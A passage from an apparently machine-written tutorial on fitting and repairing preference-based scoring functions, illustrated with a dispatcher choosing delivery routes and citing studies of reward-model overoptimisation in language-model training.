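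Users may also change their minds once they see what is possible. A dispatcher who has never considered the bypass may decide that a road's unfamiliarity matters less than they thought. Drivers who use the bypass every week will also get to know it, which raises its familiarity without changing the weights. Repeating a few old comparisons can also help show whether the dispatcher's wishes have changed. If the answers differ, they probably have; otherwise, the function is more likely to be wrong.

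### What to do after a failure

If rival functions pick different solutions, or the user prefers the baseline to the optimum, the program should collect more comparisons near the optimum. It can pair the optimum with other high-scoring solutions, refit the weights, optimise again, and repeat until the optimum stops changing. Wen and colleagues found that test pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the outcome for best-of-n, while pairs of a good and a middling response were best for PPO, which optimised more aggressively. A solver that always returns the optimum probably needs comparisons even closer to the top.

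If the user consistently prefers some solutions to others whose measures are equal, someone has to find out what differs, add it as a measure and collect answers about pairs in which it varies. If the rejected solutions break a rule, that rule should become a constraint instead.

Until the function is repaired, restricting the search can limit the damage. For a language model, the developer can choose from fewer candidates or stop training earlier. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true score reached at a given divergence.

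For routes, the program can keep the solver near the solutions the dispatcher has judged by limiting familiarity, but the result depends on the limits. Requiring familiarity of at least 0.4 excludes the bypass, and the solver returns the old road. Requiring familiarity between 0.4 and 0.5, as in the original pairs, excludes the old road too. The solver then returns route A, and the regret rises from 0.5 to 1.2.
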